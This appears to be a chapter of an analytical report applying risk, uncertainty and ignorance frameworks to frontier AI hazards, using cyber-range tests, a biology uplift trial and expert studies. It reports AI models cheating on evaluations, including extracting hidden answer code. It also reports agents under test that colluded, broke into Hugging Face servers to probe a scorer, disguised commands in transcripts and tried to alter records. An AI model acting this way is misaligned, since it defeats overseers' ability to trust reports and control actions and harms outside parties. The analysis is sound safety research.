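The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

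Ten runs leave a lot of room for luck:

| Model | Completed runs | 95 per cent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |

These intervals follow the same logic as the Poisson intervals for reactor accidents.

The increase from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine runs in total, the newer one would complete six or more of them about 18 per cent of the time by chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had failed to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes the later version as much stronger.

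A score of zero needs the same caution. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5 per cent, but ten failures in ten runs cannot establish that, because a model that succeeded 5 per cent of the time would still fail all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

Under the rule they propose, a model needs extra safeguards if the lower end of its interval is above zero. They chose the lower end so that the decision would not depend on one lucky run. But with their method, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the decision would still depend on one run. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would trigger the safeguards in about 40 per cent of ten-run tests.

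AISI could narrow the intervals by running more tests. With about 380 runs, it could estimate a success rate near one half to within five percentage points. That estimate would be a sound probability, in the strict sense of risk, that this version of the model completes this attack with this computing budget.

The success rate in this test would still not be the probability that a real company loses control of its network, because the model starts with access to the network and nobody tries to stop it. Real networks often have staff and software that look for intruders, but in the test the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. Repeated runs on one network also don't show how much the success rate varies between networks.

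The test can also understate the danger, because AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model work longer.

In terms of the five factors, the test measures capability on one network and leaves out defence. Anterola and colleagues use the completion rate as their evidence for how often one class of criminal would succeed, although they acknowledge that it does not directly estimate success in real attacks. It is hard to say how much to correct the rate until someone tests the same models against active defenders.

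### A laboratory trial with novices

For biological weapons, the capability factor covers several kinds of work. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of succeeding at each. Language models help most at stages where the obstacle is a lack of information. Other stages depend on materials or tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing.

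Suppose a novice has a 50 per cent chance of getting the information right and a 1 per cent chance of managing everything else. Perfect information would raise the chance of success only from 0.5 to 1 per cent. But an analyst can also make the danger look too small by assuming that each stage has only one route. Three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 27 per cent chance that at least one works. (These figures are also invented.)

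In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with the practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

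The researchers assigned 76 participants at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
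|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to tell these possibilities apart.

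Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 86 per cent. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

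In the same model, AI makes the whole sequence an estimated 1.32 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the figure of 1.4 to each of the three core tasks would overstate this as 2.7 times.

The AI group did get further on average. A larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

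This is better evidence than a set of exam questions, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group was more able to begin with. But the trial tested mid-2025 models, and newer ones may help more. It also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Finally, a ratio of 1.4 gives a probability only when multiplied by a baseline, and Anterola and colleagues give no figure for how often people attempt such attacks. They find the evidence on biological misuse too thin to support a numerical threshold.

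Even a precise ratio would not show whether a model was too dangerous to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for promising to act if its model gives a non-expert "material uplift" towards a weapon without saying how much uplift is material. Under that policy, the developer could treat a ratio of 1.4 as either above or below the threshold.

### What "cannot rule out" means

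Developers often report a conclusion about a threshold instead of a probability. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

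"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI had not shown that Astra was below the Critical level. The phrase gives no probability that Astra was above it, so two engineers who put that chance at 3 per cent and 70 per cent could both sign the statement.

The phrase puts the burden of proof on claims of safety. OpenAI had taken a similar approach to biology in 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as having reached the High level, below Critical, although it did "not have definitive evidence" of this. Peterson accepts this kind of precaution about beliefs. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, so in this case the warning came before a firmer finding.

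Ruling out a dangerous capability can take many tests. If a model fails to break into a protected system in ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 31 per cent. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, and the result would apply only to systems like the ones they tested.

Regulators do not necessarily insist on a probability either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate serious risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the formats it accepts:

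| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| A score in words | "moderate" or "critical" |
| A matrix in words | probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| A matrix in numbers | a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros |
| A probability distribution | a probability for each possible amount of damage |

The code also allows other adequate formats, so developers do not have to invent figures. But a regulator cannot easily compare one company's "unlikely" with another's or score its accuracy afterwards. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range of percentages with a grade for the knowledge behind it, which would be more informative without requiring false precision.

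### The case for numerical models

Several groups have tried to apply nuclear safety methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes how to search for hazards, trace the paths from an AI system to a harm, and record the assessor's reasoning in a workbook. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the factors for chosen scenarios and combines them by simulation. It relies on expert judgement because historical data are scarce.

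Murray and colleagues applied that method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple email fraud to espionage by states. For each one, they estimated the harm without AI and then how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain test problems. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and revised them after discussing them in a workshop. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

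In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in 2025 increased the expected harm. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them mainly as a starting point for others to correct.

The best argument offered for publishing the numbers is that experts can then find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a danger "serious" may never discover that one expects more attackers and the other expects each attack to do more damage. If the disagreement is about the number of attackers, another test of the AI model's skill is unlikely to resolve it.

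A rough model may also be enough for a decision. Anterola and colleagues estimate that an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could use it through a public service. They compare this with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from Californian law. All their results scale with their starting figure of $500 billion for current losses. Replacing it with $100 billion or $1 trillion would give about $14 billion or $136 billion, both well above the benchmark. The uncertainty about current losses therefore does not affect their conclusion about public access, just as the ministry could rule out going without the pesticide before knowing the exact probability of bad conditions.

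That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Anterola and colleagues' estimates of how much AI helps attackers are assumptions, and varying the starting figure does not test them. The benchmark is also very low for a worldwide annual total, since the Californian figure it comes from applies to a single incident, as they acknowledge. An increase of only 0.2 per cent in $500 billion would reach it. A slightly better tool for writing fraudulent emails might do that without making a catastrophe any more likely.

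Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as email fraud. The model also omits the benefits of defensive AI, which can filter emails and repair software. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the assumptions about ordinary fraud are the first to check when challenging the result.

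### Disagreement among experts

The experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do. This disagreement grew as Murray and colleagues asked about more capable AI, the case that matters most for planning. The experts agreed more closely about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed one.

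Some answers were hard to explain. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attacks without AI, possibly after overlooking that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges to allow for the chance that they were wrong. Some did, but others were just as confident as the rest of the group.

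The simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, but their estimates are not necessarily more accurate. On the one scenario both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. The researchers suspect that the simulated experts' estimates may be too low, and that their personas may have been too similar to produce a real range of opinion.

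There is even less evidence to support estimates of a wider catastrophe, such as people losing control of an AI system. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control. Suppose one expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next 75 years at 1 per cent, and another puts it at 20 per cent. If the danger is the same every year, the first estimate implies a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding it over the next decade, and the second implies 97 per cent. As with the hydrologists' flood estimates, ten years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence of which expert was right.

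### The case against a single figure

An analyst's method can also make a number wrong. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts reasoned that 2025 models might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very costly attacks from the calculation.

If nine attacks in ten cost £1 million and the tenth costs £100 million, the average is £10.9 million. An estimator who forgets the rare case and writes "between £1 million and £3 million" gives an average of about £2 million, which understates the expected harm by about four fifths. Someone who sees only the final figure would not notice the mistake.

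Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that a single score can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", especially when people use scores to compare different kinds of harm or to allocate money. Stirling made the same complaint about the energy cost studies. Publishing the range and the assumptions, as Murray and colleagues do, answers much of this complaint, but readers may remember only the headline number.

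In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot list all the catastrophes that frontier AI might cause, even with better data. They therefore think the problem "exceeds the domain of Knightian uncertainty", in which people at least know what might happen. If a new medicine damages the liver, doctors know what the damage looks like and where to look for it, but nobody has a comparable list of symptoms for frontier AI.

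They still propose making numerical estimates. One team would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In 2024, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a specified amount of explosive and wind direction.

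The insurers could answer because the scenario fixed almost everything except the losses, so they had to estimate only one of the five factors, the consequence. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask underwriters for the probability of each disaster, which is much harder to judge when nothing like it has happened. Their proposal would lengthen the list of outcomes but would not by itself provide a sound basis for the probabilities.

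### Where these hazards belong in the table

Whether a question about frontier AI counts as one of risk depends on how narrow it is:

| Question | State |
|---|---|
| How often does this model complete this simulated attack? | Risk, after enough runs |
| How much did mid-2025 models help novices with laboratory tasks? | Close to risk, with a wide interval |
| How much harm will AI-assisted cyberattacks do next year? | Uncertainty |
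| How likely is an AI-assisted biological attack? | Uncertainty |
| How likely is a kind of catastrophe that nobody has described? | Ignorance |

Only the last placement has direct support in published work. Carpenter and colleagues use Knight's terms instead of Stirling's, but they describe a catastrophe that analysts cannot list, which is what Stirling means by ignorance. Murray and colleagues similarly call a completely new kind of AI-enabled attack an "unknown unknown" and say their method cannot handle it. The other four placements are inferences from the evidence, not the researchers' own classifications.

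More data could move cyberattacks towards the risk quadrant. AISI is building simulated networks with active defenders, which would provide some evidence about the defence factor. Laws that require companies to report incidents could improve the counts of attempts and losses. Biological attacks will be harder to move, because a similar record would require many real attacks.

But even good records soon go out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. AISI warns that the estimate rests on few models and few long tasks. If that rate held, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, and an insurer with a full year of claims from AI-assisted attacks would mostly have records of attacks that used much weaker models than the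 current ones.

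## Disputed and unforeseen outcomes of frontier AI

People can watch an AI model finish a task and still disagree about whether it succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The same test runs produced three very different estimates, depending on how METR scored cheating.

### One model with three time horizons

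METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon therefore does not show how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

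METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
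| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester excludes those four tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and well within it under the last.

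More test runs would narrow the intervals, but they would not show which rule to use for deciding what counts as success. People can still disagree about that after reading the same transcripts, so the disagreement belongs under ambiguity.

Each rule for scoring cheating suits a different purpose. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure. Someone worried about how a model might get around obstacles can learn from the cheating, because finding a flaw in a test takes skill. But 270 hours probably overstates that skill, since a flaw may be easy to exploit even when the proper solution would take a long time. Excluding the cheating is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

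This is a mild case of ambiguity, because if METR could build tasks on which no model could cheat, the three figures would converge without anyone changing their values.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

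Those two conclusions correspond to different questions on Stirling's list. The comparison with existing models concerns "is this worse than what we have now?", and the threshold concerns "is this tolerable?". A regulator who made only the comparison could approve a long series of small increases, which a fixed threshold would prevent. If each new model had a horizon 40 per cent longer than the last, the sixth model's horizon would be about 7.5 times that of the model before the series.

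METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI noticed and reported this behaviour, it would probably notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Both points are reasonable, and together they mean that the amount of visible cheating is a poor guide to safety unless testers have other evidence.

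### Which harms count

People disagree about which harms an assessment of frontier AI should include. Some are most concerned about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Others put more weight on concentrated power, lost jobs, or discrimination by systems already in use.

| Harm | What people could still dispute after the event |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether a system that breaks rules to pass a test is out of control |
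| Concentrated power | Whether power that a company gains lawfully is a harm |
| Lost jobs | Whether a job counts as lost if the worker soon finds another at lower pay |
| Discrimination | Whether to compare software with perfect fairness or with human recruiters |

Official standards do not settle which outcomes to include. Ziosi and colleagues compare two definitions of risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people.

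A developer using the general definition might record a lost customer as a risk, but record a stranger's lost job only if it affected the developer's own objectives. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for frontier AI because its main aim is to protect life and physical integrity, but lost jobs and concentrated power do not fit easily under that aim either. Two developers could each follow a recognised standard and still list different harms before testing anything.

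Some of this disagreement is about probability. An official may pay little attention to loss of control because she thinks it very unlikely. Her colleagues could test this by asking what she would do if she thought the probability was 5 per cent. If she would then make loss of control her priority, they disagree about the facts, but if she would still put discrimination first because it is already happening, they disagree about values.

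Regulators' decisions also depend on which question they ask. In an invented example, human recruiters invite 20 per cent of male applicants and 12 per cent of equally qualified women to an interview, while a new AI system invites 20 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the women. A regulator who asks whether the system is worse than current practice will approve it, one who asks whether it treats women fairly will refuse it, and one who asks which option is best might recommend removing names from applications instead.

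Looking at one employer at a time could also hide mistakes that many employers share. Different recruiters make different mistakes, so if one rejects a woman, another may still interview her. But if 500 employers buy the same system, it may reject her at all of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were working as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. Some of the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to.

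OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others.

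The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their messages that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. It adds that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

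Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents had disguised commands in their own transcripts, in about 7 per cent of those examined and always on a small scale. They had only six days at OpenAI and a great deal of material, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also omitted some of the activity. OpenAI's account matches theirs on the main points, but it is not fully independent because it drew partly on their work.

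### Whether anyone had warned of it

Researchers already knew that AI systems sometimes cheat to get a high score. OpenAI gives an example from a decade earlier, in which a system playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Carpenter and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Toby Shevlane and others warned more generally that developers could not fully anticipate how models would behave alongside other agents, and that capable models might find creative ways to reach their goals.

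OpenAI also had more specific warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff investigated it and decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired the affected system and let testing resume. OpenAI says that the people leading that response did not know how significant the messages were.

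For those leaders, this was close to what the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance, because somebody in the company had relevant knowledge that did not reach them. The staff looked into the alarm but misjudged it, so "neglect" would be too strong a word for the decision in June. The signs are also easier to recognise in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many similar alarms that month were harmless.

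Some of what happened surprised even a specialist. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says in her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. She did not expect the scale, the amount of messaging, the agents' real aims, or that they would help one another and try to alter the records.

The break-in therefore began as a mixture of uncertainty and ignorance. People could have listed "an agent under test attacks another company" as an outcome, but could not have given it a sound probability. Few people, if any, seem to have imagined hundreds of agents with different tasks organising a joint attack to fool a scorer. Because it was partly foreseeable, the case is closer to BSE, where officials knew of a similar disease in sheep, than to CFCs, whose effect on ozone nobody at first suspected.

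The incident also weakens the reassurance METR took in June from OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. But these tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so they do not show how quickly OpenAI would notice similar behaviour elsewhere.

People who have read the same reports still disagree about what happened. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company sees its problem as mostly prosaic. To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In a reply, one reader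 suggests the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks.

Cotra's "halfway" is a judgement, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The reader's description fits much of the evidence but not all, because some agents helped others without any benefit to their own task. More transcripts might show what the agents were doing, but people could still disagree about whether to call it a loss of control.

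### Writing scenarios and estimating their cost

Carpenter and colleagues, writing the year before the break-in, argued that analysts cannot yet describe some AI harms, partly because nobody has thought of them and partly because AI has no agreed categories of harm. They added that probability calculations require outcomes that people can describe and tell apart. Medicine took more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let people count the harm done by drugs. An analyst trying to count AI break-ins would have to decide whether to count the July break-in as one event, as 700, or as one for each company affected.

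They also warn of what the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. To counter it, they divide possible disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their method is meant to move disasters out of the last group before they occur:

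1. A team writes a detailed story of a disaster, including who acts, in what order and under what conditions.
2. Insurance underwriters who did not help to write it estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The team combines their estimates with those for disasters that have already happened, and publishes the story and the figures.
4. The team writes another story and repeats the process for as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

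Suppose a team had written a story in early 2026 about agents under test breaking into another company. If the underwriters expected this once in ten years, at a cost of £20 million, it would add 0.1 × £20 million = £2 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who doesn't write such stories might still have thought of it. If the chance of that is π, Carpenter and colleagues calculate her average error as:

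(π − 1) × frequency × cost

With π at 0.25, her estimate is £1.5 million too low on average.

But this formula measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If the true expected loss were £200,000 a year, her average figure of £500,000 would be much closer than their £2 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors by the underwriters, but in their main result they assume these errors average zero. This assumption is hard to check for disasters that have never happened. They report no trial of the method and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

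Frightening stories could also make people too anxious, and a regulator might ban something based on an exaggerated estimate. Separating the writers of these stories from the underwriters who estimate their probability should help, unless the underwriters are just as frightened. An underwriter can accept that a story is horrifying and still give it a very low probability.

The method also leaves out gradual harms. Its mathematical model separates sudden losses from gradual ones, but the scenario writers deal only with the sudden ones. They would therefore miss job losses spread over ten years, or discrimination spread over millions of small decisions. A city that used the method to plan for AI might prepare well for a power cut but make no plans for unemployment.

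Publishing the stories is also risky because criminals might learn from them, and a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest, avoid the actions people had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues would therefore keep some scenarios private. The July incident gives this concern some support because some of the agents had read a published description of the test and planned around it.

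The stories may be more useful than the numbers. Carpenter and colleagues want writers to identify points at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. A story about cooperating agents might have led OpenAI to decide in advance whom to tell about unauthorised messages. That decision would have been worthwhile even if the underwriters' £2 million figure was badly wrong.

### Counterparts to Stirling's methods

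Incident reporting is AI's closest equivalent to the monitoring Stirling recommends under ignorance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as defying users, escaping from tests or fabricating results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

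The number of incidents may well be higher, because much reporting is voluntary. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. Wijk and colleagues admit they were conscious while drafting their report that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions, but a legal duty to report would reduce this concern.

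In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first, then to more people as the developer learns how the model behaves. This makes mistakes easier to reverse if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it without having to recall downloaded copies. But staged release would not have prevented the July attack, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Precautions have to begin inside the company, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now apply its safety benchmarks to unreleased models.

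Developers have also used pauses. After the incident, OpenAI delayed some training runs and the release of its next model, Astra. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also temporarily paused some training. Pauses keep options open, but they do little good unless the developer learns something in the meantime and has decided what would justify resuming.

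OpenAI also plans to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if an alert remains unresolved. The automatic pause would help if nobody responded to an alert, but it might not have helped in June, when staff responded and decided the test could go on.

Diversity is harder to achieve. *Framing 'fracking'*, a study of British attitudes to shale gas, describes how Stirling combines precaution with diversity, both in the innovations that a society pursues and in the people it consults. Having several competing AI companies does not guarantee diversity of innovation. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said after the July attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Their models had a similar fault, so the disparity between them was lower than it looked.

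Safeguards have the same problem. A second monitoring system adds little protection if it misses the same dangerous actions as the first. Consulting a wider range of people is easier. It had a clear benefit in July because the outside investigators could give the public an account of the agents' aims that did not come only from the company.

### Arguments from ignorance, and the case for testing

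People can appeal to ignorance to argue for either stopping or continuing frontier AI development. A campaigner can say that developers should stop because nobody knows what the technology might do. A developer can reply that work should continue because nobody has identified a specific danger, or because stopping might prevent discoveries nobody has yet imagined. Neither has given a reason to think that the unknown harms are larger or smaller than the unknown benefits.

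Known features of AI agents can justify precautions against unforeseen harms, just as a pesticide's persistence in soil can. Agents can work in large numbers and reach other people's computers, and a developer that shuts them down afterwards cannot make stolen data secret again. These features are a good reason to isolate tests more strictly, which would limit many kinds of surprise with modest drawbacks. They are a weaker reason to halt all development, because that decision also depends on the benefits lost and on what other developers would do.

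OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. If so, a pause by one company would only delay the danger, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. Carpenter and colleagues also reject the idea that a regulator should impose the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined a way the world could end.

Another objection is that talk of ignorance distracts from specific threats that people can test. Simulated attacks and laboratory trials have already produced useful figures on misuse, and the July incident has also become a subject for testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the settings used for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. A regulator still has to decide which settings to assess, and Stirling lists the real-world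 conditions of use among the value judgements in any risk assessment.

The case for testing is strong where people already know what to look for. But OpenAI reviewed the incident with monitors it had improved using hindsight, so their success at finding those behaviours is little evidence of how they would handle a new one. Testing can also cause surprises. In July, OpenAI was measuring a specific threat, the ability to exploit software, when its agents attacked a company outside the test.

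### AI hazards by state

The same hazard can fall under different states of incertitude depending on the question asked about it. The placements below follow Stirling's definitions, and better evidence could change them.

| Hazard | Question | State |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests | How often does this model cheat on these tasks? | Risk, after enough runs |
| Cheating on tests | Should a task count as complete if the model cheated? | Ambiguity |
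| Attacks by agents under test | How often will next year's models attack outside systems? | Uncertainty |
| Attacks by agents under test | What might they do that nobody has thought to monitor? | Ignorance |
| Discrimination | How often does this system reject equally qualified women? | Risk, with good records |
| Discrimination | Is it acceptable if human recruiters are worse? | Ambiguity |
| Lost jobs | How many paid jobs will AI replace in ten years? | Uncertainty |
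| Lost jobs | Do lower prices make up for them? | Ambiguity |
| Concentrated power | How likely is one company to own most AI computing capacity by 2035? | Uncertainty |
| Concentrated power | At what point does its influence become a harm? | Ambiguity |
| Loss of control | How likely is a described scenario in which people cannot shut a system down? | Uncertainty |
| Loss of control | Was the July break-in an example of it? | Ambiguity |
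| Loss of control | Could it happen in a way that nobody has described? | Ignorance |
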